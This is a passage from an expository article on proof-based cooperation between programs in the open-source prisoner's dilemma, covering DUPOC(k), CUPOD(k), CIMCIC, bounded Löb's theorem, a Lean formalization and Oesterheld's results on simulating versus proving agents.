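If S is sound, the pair is also a program equilibrium, for the same reason as a pair of FairBots.

Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could cooperate in a similar way. Suppose two organisations each have a policy of cooperating once they know that the other will. Each inspects the other's policies, culture and staff, and they sign a joint statement that both are going to cooperate. The statement isn't a contract and can't be enforced. Members of each organisation read the statement and the inspection records, conclude that the other will cooperate, and so cooperate too. The theorem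 shows that some arguments of this kind are valid even though they seem circular. Most of the work is in adopting the policies and letting the other side inspect them.

### Could the threshold be infinite in practice?

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, accepted that the theorem might be true but questioned whether it applies to real programs. The axioms of PA are true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also of collections that add "non-standard" numbers, each larger than every ordinary number. If the threshold for k were non-standard, no program with an ordinary limit would reach it, and two copies of DUPOC(k) would defect in practice.

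The proof rules this out. The threshold depends on the length N of an actual text and on when one ordinary function overtakes another, so it is an ordinary number, though possibly a very large one. Non-standard numbers also play no part in DUPOC(k)'s search, which covers actual texts of at most k characters. The computer-checked version of the theorem in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* explicitly gives an ordinary number as the threshold.

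### Programs with different limits

If the two players choose different limits, a fixed limit can be too short. Suppose player 1 submits DUPOC(m) with m = 1,000,000, and player 2 submits DUPOC(n), where n is a number with ten million digits. Player 2's code contains n, so any statement that quotes this code has more than ten million characters. Player 1's program can't write down the statement it needs to prove within its limit, so it defects. Player 2's program is unexploitable, so it defects too.

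To prevent this, Critch lets the limit grow with the length of the opponent's code. If the code has ℓ characters, the program searches through proofs of up to k + G(ℓ) characters, where G is an increasing function. Player 1's program can then still read and reason about a very long opponent, and k sets how much further it searches.

Critch calls a program *G-fair* if S can prove, for every k and every opponent, that the program cooperates with the opponent whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters that the opponent cooperates with the program. The theorem on robust cooperation is that any two G-fair programs cooperate with each other if G grows fast enough and both programs' limits are large enough.

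The proof applies the bounded Löb theorem to both programs at once. Let A(m) and B(n) be G-fair programs with limits m and n, and suppose each program's code contains its own limit. Let p(k) be "A(m) and B(n) cooperate with each other for all m and n greater than k", and let f(k) be k/2.

1. Suppose p(k) has a proof of at most k/2 characters. Choose any m and n greater than k.
2. Putting m and n into this proof gives a proof that B(n) cooperates with A(m). It has at most k/2 + c log m + c log n characters, for some constant c.
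3. A(m) can search up to m + G(ℓ) characters, where ℓ is the length of B(n)'s code. Because m is greater than k, the first part of this limit covers k/2 + c log m when k is large.
4. B(n)'s code contains n, so ℓ is at least proportional to log n. If G(ℓ) eventually exceeds every multiple of ℓ, as ℓ² does, the second part of the limit covers c log n.
5. The proof is therefore short enough, and A(m) cooperates. By the same argument, B(n) cooperates.
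6. So a short enough proof of p(k) makes p(k) true. S can prove this, and by the bounded Löb theorem, it proves p(k) for all large k.

As with FairBots, the wording of the two programs doesn't matter. They don't have to follow DUPOC(k)'s rule exactly, since a G-fair program may also cooperate for other reasons. CooperateBot is G-fair because it always cooperates, so a G-fair program can be exploitable. PrudentBot's rule isn't G-fair, because it defects against CooperateBot even though CooperateBot's cooperation is easy to prove.

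Critch and colleagues see DUPOC(k) as an incentive to write clear code. Even if an opponent would cooperate, DUPOC(k) defects when the opponent's code is too tangled for a proof of this in at most k characters. Players who want its cooperation therefore have to submit programs whose cooperation others can verify. DUPOC(k) also cooperates with programs that themselves reward such clarity.

### How large does k have to be?

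The theorem proves that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. To calculate it for two copies of DUPOC(k), one would have to choose a proof system and a programming language, write out the proofs in full and count their characters. Levine poses this as an open problem and writes that a good explicit bound would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". As a first step, Levine suggests choosing a weak proof system and two particular programs, then using a computer to find the smallest limit at which they cooperate.

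For the best-studied system, a version of PA with extra symbols for the two actions, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves an upper limit on the length of proofs about proofs. This limit grows as the 16th power of the original proof's length, while Critch and colleagues had assumed it grows in proportion to that length. The theorem still holds because the limit only has to apply to the proof of L(k), whose length grows as a power of log k. The 16th power of that length is still a fixed power of log k, so it is smaller than k once k is large enough.

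But k may have to be very large before the check fits within the limit. If g(k) is (log₂ k)² and checking a proof of n characters takes n¹⁶ characters, the check takes (log₂ k)³² characters. This is less than k only when k is greater than 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. The true threshold could be far smaller, since the 16th power is only an upper bound and a better choice of g would also help. Still, the known bounds don't establish cooperation at any limit a computer could search.

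Critch and colleagues also ask for a version of provability logic that tracks proof lengths. The program Barasz and Herreshoff wrote to calculate outcomes between modal agents could then report the proof-length limit each agent needs as well as what the agent does.

### Proving that a search fails

PA can't prove that an unlimited search for a proof will fail, but it can prove this of a length-limited search that fails, because there are only finitely many texts to check. That proof may have to be longer than the limit on the search.

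*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* demonstrates this with a program called AntiBot. When it plays against itself, AntiBot looks for a proof of at most k characters that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, so the proof system would have proved something false, which a sound system cannot do. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot defects.

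The statement "AntiBot defects" is therefore true but has no proof of at most k characters. A proof that the search fails can't be much shorter than k characters either, because a few more lines would turn it into a proof that AntiBot defects. By contrast, the length of the proof that two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate grows only with log k. DUPOC(k) can therefore easily fail to prove that an opponent cooperates if the opponent does so only because its own search has failed.

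### The cost of searching

Even if the threshold turned out to be small, checking texts one by one would take far too long. The search code that Critch and colleagues print uses an alphabet of 100 characters, so there are about 100ⁿ texts of n characters. For a proof of just 20 characters, there would be about 10⁴⁰ texts to check, which would take more than 10²³ years at a billion texts per second.

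Oesterheld had raised this as an objection to proof-based cooperation when he proposed the ε-grounded FairBot, which needs far fewer steps against a copy.

Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, only on the program cooperating if there is a proof within the limit. A player could therefore have the program begin with the proof that two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate. Against a copy, the program would check this one proof, find it valid and cooperate in a fraction of a second. In their view, proving can take less computation than mutual simulation this way, because a single proof replaces the whole chain of nested runs. Oesterheld himself suggested to Filan that a simulating program could recognise certain patterns in the code and skip the simulation, which would save time in much the same way.

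Trying the right proof first is less fragile than CliqueBot's comparison of texts, because the program can keep searching if the first proof doesn't fit. But the proof has to match the details of both programs. If the opponent implements the same rule differently, the proof needs adapting, which a blind search won't do in time. Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between how much the programs may differ and how quickly they can verify each other. They expect practical versions to search as proof assistants such as HOL and Coq do, using rules of thumb to find promising steps.

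Trying texts in a better order also saves no time when the search fails. Against DefectBot, DUPOC(k) has to rule out every text of up to k characters before it defects. It could save time by stopping when it finds a proof that the opponent defects, but that would make it a different program, which would need a new proof that it cooperates with its own kind. The ε-grounded FairBot, by contrast, needs at most one short simulation to respond to DefectBot.

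In 2022, Critch and colleagues asked, as an open problem, whether two copies of DUPOC(k), written in HOL or Coq with a guided proof search, could finish a game on an ordinary computer and cooperate. They conjectured that the copies could, and asked how much the two implementations could differ and still do so.

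## Other proof-searching programs and the outcomes they reach

DUPOC(k) searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and it defects if it finds none. A program could search for a proof of a different statement, or cooperate by default. Critch and colleagues worked out how several such programs play, and some do the opposite of what one would expect from their rules.

### CUPOD(k): cooperate unless there is a proof of defection

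```
CUPOD(k)(opponent):
    for each text of at most k characters:
        if it is a proof that opponent(this program) = defect:
            defect
    cooperate
```

CUPOD(k) cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect, so if its proof system is sound, it never defects against a cooperator. Under the same condition, DUPOC(k) never cooperates with a defector.

CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, since no proof about DefectBot fits into ten characters. CUPOD(1,000,000,000) can find the proof, so it defects. But an opponent can exploit even a large limit by defecting in code too tangled to analyse within k characters. Clear code is more useful against DUPOC(k), which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate.

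Two copies of CUPOD(k) defect against each other when k is large, although many readers expected CUPOD(k) to reach mutual cooperation more easily than DUPOC(k) because it seems kinder. Let p(k) be the statement "CUPOD(k) defects against CUPOD(k)". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, each copy finds it and defects, so p(k) is true. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that p(k) has a proof short enough for both copies to find.

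Two copies of CUPOD cooperate when their proof-length limits are small. Two copies of CUPOD(10), for example, cooperate because the limit is too short for either program even to write down the statement it would need to prove in order to defect. When both limits are large enough, both programs defect.

### CIMCIC: cooperate if cooperating implies the opponent's cooperation

DUPOC(k) cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates. CIMCIC(k), short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent", instead searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates if CIMCIC(k) does.

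```
CIMCIC(k)(opponent):
    search all texts of at most k characters for a proof that
        if this program cooperates with opponent,
        then opponent cooperates with this program
    if there is one: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

CIMCIC(k) is unexploitable if its proof system is sound. It cooperates only after proving that if it cooperates, its opponent does too, so whenever it cooperates, the opponent also cooperates.

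Two exact copies of CIMCIC cooperate with each other. Each looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. Because the programs are identical, both halves of that conditional are the same statement, and "if A, then A" has a very short proof. If the players wrote their programs differently, proving that they cooperate requires the bounded theorem. A few extra lines turn a proof that both programs cooperate into a proof of each program's conditional, so both would cooperate if such a proof existed and was short enough. By the theorem, it does exist for large k. The same argument shows that CIMCIC(k) and DUPOC(k) cooperate with each other.

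Without a limit on proof length, CIMCIC's rule is equivalent to FairBot's. If CIMCIC cooperates, PA can prove that it does. Combining that proof with the proof that CIMCIC's cooperation implies the opponent's gives a proof that the opponent cooperates. Conversely, a proof that the opponent cooperates also proves that the opponent cooperates if CIMCIC does. With a limit, the combined proof may be too long, so CIMCIC(k) and DUPOC(k) could act differently against some opponents.

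### DIMCID, and an error in the 2022 paper

DIMCID(k) is meant to pre-empt exploitation. It defects if it proves that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection, and cooperates otherwise. Critch and colleagues proved that, for large k, DIMCID(k) defects against itself, and DIMCID(k) and CUPOD(k) defect against each other. They also gave an example in which DIMCID(k) cooperates with CooperateBot.

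That example is wrong for large k. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux and colleagues prove that DIMCID(k) defects against every opponent once k is large enough. Against CooperateBot, the conditional is "if DIMCID(k) cooperates, then CooperateBot defects". CooperateBot never defects, so the conditional is true only if DIMCID(k) defects. DIMCID(k) therefore defects if it finds a proof that it defects, and by the bounded theorem it finds one.

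The argument works for any opponent because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. A proof that DIMCID(k) defects is therefore almost a proof that its cooperation would imply anything, including the opponent's defection. DIMCID(k) defects when it finds that second proof, regardless of what the opponent would actually do.

CIMCIC(k) avoids this problem. A proof that it defects would also prove the conditional it searches for, but CIMCIC(k) would then cooperate, making the proof's conclusion false. A sound system therefore contains no such proof.

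Exchanging cooperation and defection throughout CIMCIC's rule gives a program that Duclaux and colleagues call DIMDID, which defects if it proves that its own defection implies the opponent's. DIMCID is a different program, although it looks like CIMCIC's mirror image. DIMDID(k) also defects against itself, but it does cooperate with CooperateBot.

### A version of DUPOC that randomises

Critch and colleagues also describe a probabilistic DUPOC, PDUPOC(k, q). It searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q, and otherwise it defects.

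When the program plays a copy of itself, a short enough proof of "this program cooperates with probability at least q" would make both copies cooperate with probability q, making the statement true. The bounded theorem again shows that such a proof exists. Each copy then defects with probability 1 − q, so the probability that at least one defects is at most 2(1 − q), and both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. If their random draws are independent, both cooperate with probability q². For q = 0.9, the lower bound is 0.8 and the probability with independent draws is 0.81.

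With the standard payoffs, each copy averages 1 + 2q, or 2.8 at q = 0.9. No opponent can earn more against PDUPOC(k, q). If an opponent cooperates with probability x ≥ q, it earns at most 1 − x + 3q, which is highest at x = q. If x < q, no sound proof can show that x ≥ q, so PDUPOC defects and the opponent earns at most 1. Two copies are therefore a program equilibrium when k is large.

### Why the default action is not the outcome

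| Program | Searches for a proof that | If it finds one | By default | Against a copy, for large k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC(k) | the opponent cooperates | cooperates | defects | both cooperate |
| CUPOD(k) | the opponent defects | defects | cooperates | both defect |
| CIMCIC(k) | its cooperation implies the opponent's | cooperates | defects | both cooperate |
| DIMCID(k) | its cooperation implies the opponent's defection | defects | cooperates | both defect |
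| PDUPOC(k, q) | the opponent cooperates with probability at least q | cooperates with probability q | defects | both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1 |

None of these programs falls back on its default when it plays a copy of itself. The bounded theorem guarantees a proof of whichever outcome the programs would bring about on finding a proof of it, whether that is mutual cooperation or mutual defection. That outcome is the opposite of the default, so a player who wants mutual cooperation should choose defection as the default.

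Time-limited simulation works the other way round, since two BudgetBots run out of time and fall back on their default.

Critch and colleagues compare these proofs to self-fulfilling prophecies and cite a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that depends on the patient's belief in it. Smullyan used Löb's theorem to argue that the cure is bound to work. The comparison fits only if acting on the proof makes the proved statement true. AntiBot cooperates if it proves that it defects, so acting on the proof would make the statement false, and AntiBot's search fails.

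### Can institutions cooperate this way?

Critch and colleagues use the term "cooperative affidavit" for the joint statement that two institutions sign after inspecting each other. Each institution's policy is to cooperate once it knows that the other will. This corresponds to DUPOC(k)'s rule, and the theorem shows that programs with this rule do cooperate. The theorem gives less support to the affidavit's first line, that the document itself is a self-fulfilling prediction of cooperation, because the theorem's proof uses a specially built sentence about its own provability, not a document that simply announces that it is correct. Critch and colleagues conjectured that Löb's theorem also has a proof of the affidavit's form, beginning "this proof is a proof of C", and listed finding one as an open problem. Such a proof would have to refer to itself more indirectly, because it would never end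 if it checked all its own lines one by one and then added more. Critch's later argument from Payor's lemma, in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, avoids the special sentence but doesn't prove Löb's theorem.

Most institutions also can't meet the theorem's assumptions. Its reasoners must represent computations, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about those derivations and the resources they take. Critch and colleagues regard these abilities as part of general intelligence and expect the results to extend beyond formal proof, but they leave the necessary definitions of belief to later work. A program also has to follow the code its opponent read, but an institution's staff may ignore the policies they showed the inspectors, in which case the affidavit does not prove how the institution will act.

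Inspection usually yields strong evidence rather than proof. PDUPOC allows for random actions but still needs a proof about their probabilities. According to *Comparing Payor & Löb*, cooperation based on Löb's theorem can also depend on the exact strength of each side's proof system, even when both sides trust both systems.

Critch and colleagues also warn, based on CUPOD, that two institutions may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they then open their records to each other, each may find grounds to expect defection and so defect. Changing CUPOD(10) to CUPOD(k) with a large k produces exactly this switch from cooperation to defection among programs, though it doesn't show how often the switch happens among people. Critch and colleagues advise institutions that expect to become more transparent to adopt DUPOC-like policies first.

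They mention stereotypes, teachers' expectations and currency crises as possible applications of the theorem. In many economic models of a currency crisis, both a crisis and its absence are consistent with people's expectations, and the model doesn't determine which will occur. But for two DUPOCs or two CUPODs, the rules allow only one outcome. It can also be hard to tell whether a real crisis was self-fulfilling. The authors cite Paul Krugman's 1996 argument that the currency crises of the 1990s were weaker evidence of self-fulfilling crises than some researchers had claimed, because economic conditions might have made them inevitable.

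In a game played once, players need some reason to believe that everyone will follow the same Nash equilibrium, and discussion or a mediator may give them one. Critch and colleagues argue that players who can learn this much about each other could often reveal binding commitments instead, and do better than the Nash equilibrium. This seems most plausible for software and for institutions that can change their own rules. People who only talk about their plans reveal much less than a program's source code does.

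### Why DUPOC(k) against CUPOD(k) was hard to settle

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k) and CUPOD(k) cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. DUPOC(k) is unexploitable, which rules out the reverse. Three possibilities remain:

- **Both cooperate.** DUPOC(k) proves that CUPOD(k) will cooperate.
- **Both defect.** CUPOD(k) proves that DUPOC(k) will defect.
- **DUPOC(k) defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates.** Neither program finds a proof.

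The bounded theorem doesn't help here because it shows that searches succeed, and the conjecture requires both searches to fail. CUPOD(k) cooperates only if its search fails, so to prove that it cooperates, DUPOC(k) would have to prove that the search fails. A proof of the conjecture therefore has to show that CUPOD(k)'s search fails and that DUPOC(k) can't prove this within k characters.

CUPOD(k) is DUPOC(k) with cooperation and defection exchanged, but this symmetry isn't enough to show that the two programs play opposite actions. Critch and colleagues noted that the exchange doesn't extend to the proof checker. If the proof system represents cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, for example, a proof about one action may have no counterpart of the same length about the other.

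### Exchanging cooperation and defection inside proofs

Duclaux and colleagues built a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. It consists of PA with an extra symbol for each action and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Exchanging the two action symbols throughout a proof therefore produces another valid proof of the same length. They call this exchange *transposition*.

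Programs' names need the same treatment. Arithmetic can refer to a program only through its code number, and exchanging the action symbols in a proof wouldn't change an ordinary number. DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k) therefore get names based on the smaller of their two code numbers. Each name also specifies the order in which to insert the action symbols into that code, so exchanging the symbols turns one program's name into the other's.

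For these two programs, the argument is short:

1. DUPOC(k) searches for a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates with it. CUPOD(k) searches for a proof that DUPOC(k) defects against it.
2. Transposition turns each of these statements into the other, so either both have a proof of at most k symbols or neither does.
3. If both did, DUPOC(k) would cooperate and CUPOD(k) would defect. Both proofs would then have proved something false.
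4. The system is sound, so neither proof exists. Both searches fail, DUPOC(k) defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates.

This confirms the conjecture for every k, not just large ones. With the standard payoffs, when the two programs play against each other, DUPOC(k) gets 4 and CUPOD(k) gets 0. When k is large, two CUPODs earn 1 each, and either player could earn 4 by switching to DUPOC(k), so two CUPODs are not a program equilibrium.

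The general theorem is that any program and its transposed version play opposite actions against each other. CIMCIC(k) and DIMDID(k) are another such pair, and since CIMCIC(k) is unexploitable, it must be the one that defects. The theorem also relates the outcomes of different matches. Because two DUPOCs cooperate with each other, their transposed versions, two CUPODs, defect against each other.

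The argument requires both programs to use the same limit and a proof system that treats the two actions alike, so it doesn't determine the outcome of the match for every system that Critch and colleagues' assumptions allow.

### Outcomes that depend on the length of a proof

The result for DIMCID also settles another of the 2022 problems, how DUPOC(k) plays against DIMCID(k). For large k, DIMCID(k) always defects, so DUPOC(k) finds no proof that DIMCID(k) cooperates, and it defects too.

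The match between CUPOD(k) and CIMCIC(k) is still undecided. Duclaux and colleagues prove that for large k it has one of three outcomes:

- If CIMCIC(k) proves its conditional, both cooperate.
- If it doesn't, but CUPOD(k) proves that CIMCIC(k) defects, both defect.
- If neither finds its proof, CUPOD(k) cooperates and CIMCIC(k) defects.

The outcome depends on how long it takes to prove that a search has failed. Suppose a program searches for a proof of an obviously false statement. A sound system has no such proof, so the search fails. But to prove that the search fails, the system must in effect prove that it has no proof of a contradiction within about k symbols.

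The system can always prove that it has no contradiction within n symbols, but the proof may be too long. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that any such proof must be at least as long as some fixed power of n. Duclaux and colleagues do not know whether a proof of about n symbols exists, but one would exist if any of the undecided searches succeeded.

Even a simple program called CupodTrollBot raises this question. It searches for a proof that its opponent's text is exactly CUPOD(k), defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. DUPOC(k)'s text is different, so CupodTrollBot cooperates with it. But DUPOC(k) cooperates only if it can prove, within k symbols, that CupodTrollBot's search through proofs of up to k symbols finds none. If that proof fits within the limit, both cooperate. Otherwise, DUPOC(k) defects and gets 4.

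The twelve programs in the paper's main comparison form 78 pairings, counting each program against itself. The authors settle 69 of them for large k, and the other nine depend on whether certain proofs fit within the limit. The authors assume in their calculations that these proofs don't fit, then repeat the full-transparency analysis and the partial-transparency experiments assuming that they do.

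### A bounded PrudentBot

Critch and colleagues asked whether a version of PrudentBot with limited proof lengths exists. They hoped that such programs could drive CooperateBots out of a population, leaving DefectBots with fewer programs to exploit. Duclaux and colleagues define a version that cooperates if it finds two proofs, each at most k symbols long, showing that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot.

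The bounded PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, as intended, but it may also defect against a copy of itself. Both it and DUPOC(k) defect against DefectBot only because their search for a proof of cooperation fails. To cooperate with either program, PrudentBot must prove that this search fails, and its proof can be no longer than the longest proof the search covers. If such short proofs exist, PrudentBot cooperates with itself, DUPOC(k) and CIMCIC(k). If they don't, PrudentBot and each of these opponents defect against each other, so two PrudentBots earn 1 each, while two DUPOCs would earn 3 each.

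In the unlimited version of PrudentBot, Barasz and colleagues use PA+1 for the second search. A bounded version could use a larger limit for that search instead. But the bounded PrudentBot that Duclaux and colleagues analyse uses the same limit for both searches, and nobody has shown that it cooperates with itself.

### Checking the proofs by computer, and running the programs

Duclaux and colleagues wrote their definitions and proofs in Lean 4, a version of the language that A. M. Berns used for modal agents. As far as they know, their work is the first computer-checked treatment of such programs with limits on proof length.

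The project has about 159,000 lines of code and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. It adds no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The authors designed the definitions and theorem statements, while AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Lean checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them, but a reader still has to check that the ten basic definitions mean what they should.

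About 96,000 of the lines prove the upper limit on the length of proofs about proofs. Critch and colleagues had assumed such a limit. Now that it is proved, the result that two DUPOCs cooperate no longer depends on an unproved assumption about the proof system.

The Lean work proves what the programs would do without running their searches, which the authors call "computationally impractical", so it does not show whether two copies of DUPOC(k) could finish a game on an ordinary computer.

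### The ten problems from 2022

| Problem | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Prove Löb's theorem with a proof that refers to itself | Payor's lemma offers another route to cooperation, but doesn't prove Löb's theorem |
| 2. Find when a population containing DUPOCs comes to reward verifiable cooperation | Simulated for small sets of programs, with no general conditions |
| 3. DUPOC(k) against CUPOD(k) | Settled for a symmetric proof system: DUPOC(k) defects, CUPOD(k) cooperates |
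| 4. Run two copies of DUPOC(k) on an ordinary computer | Not settled by the Lean work |
| 5. CUPOD(k) against CIMCIC(k) | Depends on the length of certain proofs |
| 6. DUPOC(k) against DIMCID(k) | Settled: both defect for large k |
| 7. Extend provability logic to track proof lengths | Open |
| 8. Calculate the limit each program needs in a match | Open |
| 9. Build a bounded PrudentBot | Built, but its cooperation with itself depends on the length of certain proofs |
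| 10. Build a program that aims for a second-best outcome | Open |

Problem 10 adds a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defecting. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if both encroach. A player who encroaches on a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets −2.

Critch and colleagues want a program, CDEBot, that would cooperate if it could prove that both players will cooperate. Failing that, it would defect if it could prove that both will defect, and otherwise it would encroach. It should reach mutual cooperation with DUPOC(k), and mutual defection with a program that encroaches unless it proves that its opponent will defect. Mutual defection is the difficult case because CDEBot searches for a proof of it only after failing to find a proof of mutual cooperation. Any proof that CDEBot will defect must include a proof that the first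 search fails, which the bounded theorem doesn't supply.

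## Whether simulating and proving programs cooperate with each other

Two players who both want mutual cooperation may choose different methods. One might submit the ε-grounded FairBot, which usually runs its opponent and copies its move, while the other submits FairBot, which looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. If each program cooperated only with programs that use its own method, the two would defect against each other, as CliqueBots with different source code do. Barasz and colleagues compared a population of CliqueBots to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques", and the two methods would form two larger cliques.

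Oesterheld examined this question in his 2022 note and proved that the two methods are compatible.

### FairBot against the ε-grounded FairBot

Let F be the statement "FairBot cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot". Let G be the statement "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot, whatever random numbers it draws". The proof that both cooperate is short:

1. PA proves □G → F. This is FairBot's rule.
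2. PA proves F → G. The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so if FairBot cooperates, it does too.
3. PA therefore proves □G → G.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves G.
5. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, and so the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates as well.

When FairBot plays the ε-grounded FairBot, only FairBot responds to a proof about its opponent, whereas two FairBots would both do so. The ε-grounded FairBot responds to FairBot's actual move. Löb's theorem is still needed because FairBot's move depends on a proof about a program that copies that move.

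The proof doesn't depend on the value of ε. FairBot never runs its opponent, so simulating FairBot doesn't start a regress that the random chance would have to end. Even the plain simulator (ε = 0) therefore cooperates with FairBot.

Oesterheld ignores limits on proof length, but the argument also works for DUPOC(k). Let p(k) be the statement "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DUPOC(k)". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, DUPOC(k) cooperates, which makes p(k) true. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that p(k) has such a proof for every sufficiently large k.

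This match needs its own argument because the theorem in Critch (2016), *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, covers only G-fair programs, those that can be proved to cooperate whenever there is a short enough proof that the opponent will. The ε-grounded FairBot isn't G-fair. If it were, PA would have to prove, for its match against DefectBot, that if DefectBot provably cooperates, then it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove that DefectBot cooperates, which is false.

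### CIMCIC against the ε-grounded FairBot

CIMCIC cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Against the ε-grounded FairBot, this implication follows directly from the opponent's code, without Löb's theorem, because that program either cooperates outright or copies CIMCIC's move. CIMCIC therefore finds the proof and cooperates, and so does the ε-grounded FairBot.

When Oesterheld explained this result in the interview, Filan wondered about the reverse implication, that CIMCIC cooperates if the ε-grounded FairBot does. CIMCIC doesn't need to prove this, and a program that looked only for a proof of it would be easy to exploit. PA proves that DefectBot never cooperates, so it also proves "if DefectBot cooperates, this program cooperates". The program would find that proof and cooperate with DefectBot.

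### How PA can reason about a random program

PA is a theory of whole numbers and has no built-in notion of chance, so Oesterheld treats the coin flips as an input string. For ε = 1/2ⁿ, the ε-grounded FairBot is a deterministic program that cooperates outright if the string starts with n zeros.

The string is infinite, but these proofs only have to distinguish strings that start with n zeros from strings that don't. With n = 3, the program cooperates outright for one of the eight possible beginnings and runs its opponent for the other seven. The proof of G in PA shows that the program cooperates in both cases, assuming that FairBot cooperates.

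Statements about probability become statements about counting. "The program defects against DefectBot with probability at least 3/4" means that it defects for at least six of the eight beginnings. PA can prove this easily, because the program defects for seven.

Other facts about random programs are harder to prove. For example, two ε-grounded FairBots halt with probability 1, but no fixed number of random bits determines when they halt. The compatibility proofs don't need this fact, because each involves at least one program that is deterministic and doesn't simulate its opponent.

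### A looser test for PrudentBot

The original PrudentBot defects against the ε-grounded FairBot. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and no such proof exists here because the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. At ε = 0.1, PrudentBot earns 1.3 on average and its opponent earns 0.9, although both could have earned 3 by cooperating.

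Oesterheld's remedy is to replace "defects against DefectBot" with "defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ". The ε-grounded FairBot defects with probability 1 − ε, so it passes if θ is at most 1 − ε. PrudentBot then cooperates exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, as FairBot does, and the earlier proof applies. If θ is greater than 1 − ε, PrudentBot still defects. (The note's proposition puts the case θ = 1 − ε on the wrong side, but its proof and final theorem treat it correctly.)

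The looser test doesn't make PrudentBot exploitable, because PrudentBot still requires a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. Any θ above 0 still rules out CooperateBot, which never defects. But players who write their programs separately have to choose a low enough θ and a small enough ε for the programs to cooperate. For example, a PrudentBot with θ = 0.95 rejects an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1, while one with θ = 0.9 accepts it.

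PrudentBot doesn't need the stronger theory PA+1 to check how the ε-grounded FairBot plays against DefectBot, because the ε-grounded FairBot runs DefectBot and copies its move. A PrudentBot with limited proof lengths may fail to cooperate with its own copy, because it has to reason about a failed proof search. It has no such search to reason about against the ε-grounded FairBot, so with the looser test it cooperates once its limit is large enough.

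### The combined theorem

Oesterheld also proves that PrudentBot and CIMCIC cooperate. CIMCIC would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that CIMCIC defects, which would make PA inconsistent. PA+1 can therefore prove that CIMCIC defects against DefectBot, so CIMCIC passes PrudentBot's test. Each program cooperates if PA proves that the other will, so they cooperate by the same argument as two FairBots.

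Together with earlier results, this gives the main theorem of the note:

**Suppose ε is greater than 0 and at most 2/3, and θ is at most 1 − ε. Then any two programs chosen from FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot with the θ test and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other, and the pair is a program equilibrium.**

The theorem covers ten pairings, including each program against itself. Each pairing is an equilibrium because no opponent can earn more than 3 against any of the four programs. FairBot, CIMCIC and PrudentBot never cooperate with a defector, and the limit on ε ensures that a defector earns no more than 3 against the ε-grounded FairBot. A player can therefore choose any of the four programs without knowing which of them the opponent will choose.

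According to Oesterheld, simulating and proving are compatible essentially because playing against the ε-grounded FairBot is like playing against a copy of oneself. It does what the other program does, except for a small chance that it cooperates regardless.

CUPOD(k) cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect, and two copies defect against each other when k is large. The ε-grounded FairBot always has some chance of cooperating, so no sound system can prove that it will defect. CUPOD(k) therefore cooperates with it, and both players get 3. If ε were 0, both would defect, because the self-fulfilling proof of defection would exist again. Even with a positive ε, the pair is not an equilibrium, because a player facing CUPOD(k) could get 4 by submitting a program that defects but can't be proved to defect within k characters.

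### Comparing the two methods

| | ε-grounded FairBot | FairBot and DUPOC(k) |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs from the opponent's code | The code must run and halt | The code must allow a proof of cooperation, within k characters for DUPOC(k) |
| Cost against a copy | About 1/ε nested runs | Far too long for a blind search, but little if the program tries the right proof first |
| Exploitable | Yes, but DefectBot costs it only ε points on average | No, if the proof system is sound |
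| Against CooperateBot | Cooperates | Cooperates, though PrudentBot defects |
| Opaque opponents, such as neural networks | Can run them | May find no proof, and then defects |
| More than two players | Simulating everyone can go on forever, unless the programs coordinate their depth | One proof can cover the whole group |

Cooper and colleagues favour simulation because it is easy to implement and works on programs that are hard to interpret. A simulating program also treats any two opponents alike if they act alike, whereas FairBot may treat them differently if it can prove that one cooperates but can't prove that the other does.

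Critch and colleagues see the demand for a proof as an advantage because it gives players a reason to write programs that others can check. The ε-grounded FairBot does not give players that reason.

Oesterheld told Filan that he really likes the proof-based work, but questioned which programs one could prove things about in practice. Filan saw proofs as a model of players who have good beliefs about each other, whether or not those beliefs amount to proofs. Oesterheld agreed, but said the mathematics then differs somewhat from how cooperation would actually work.

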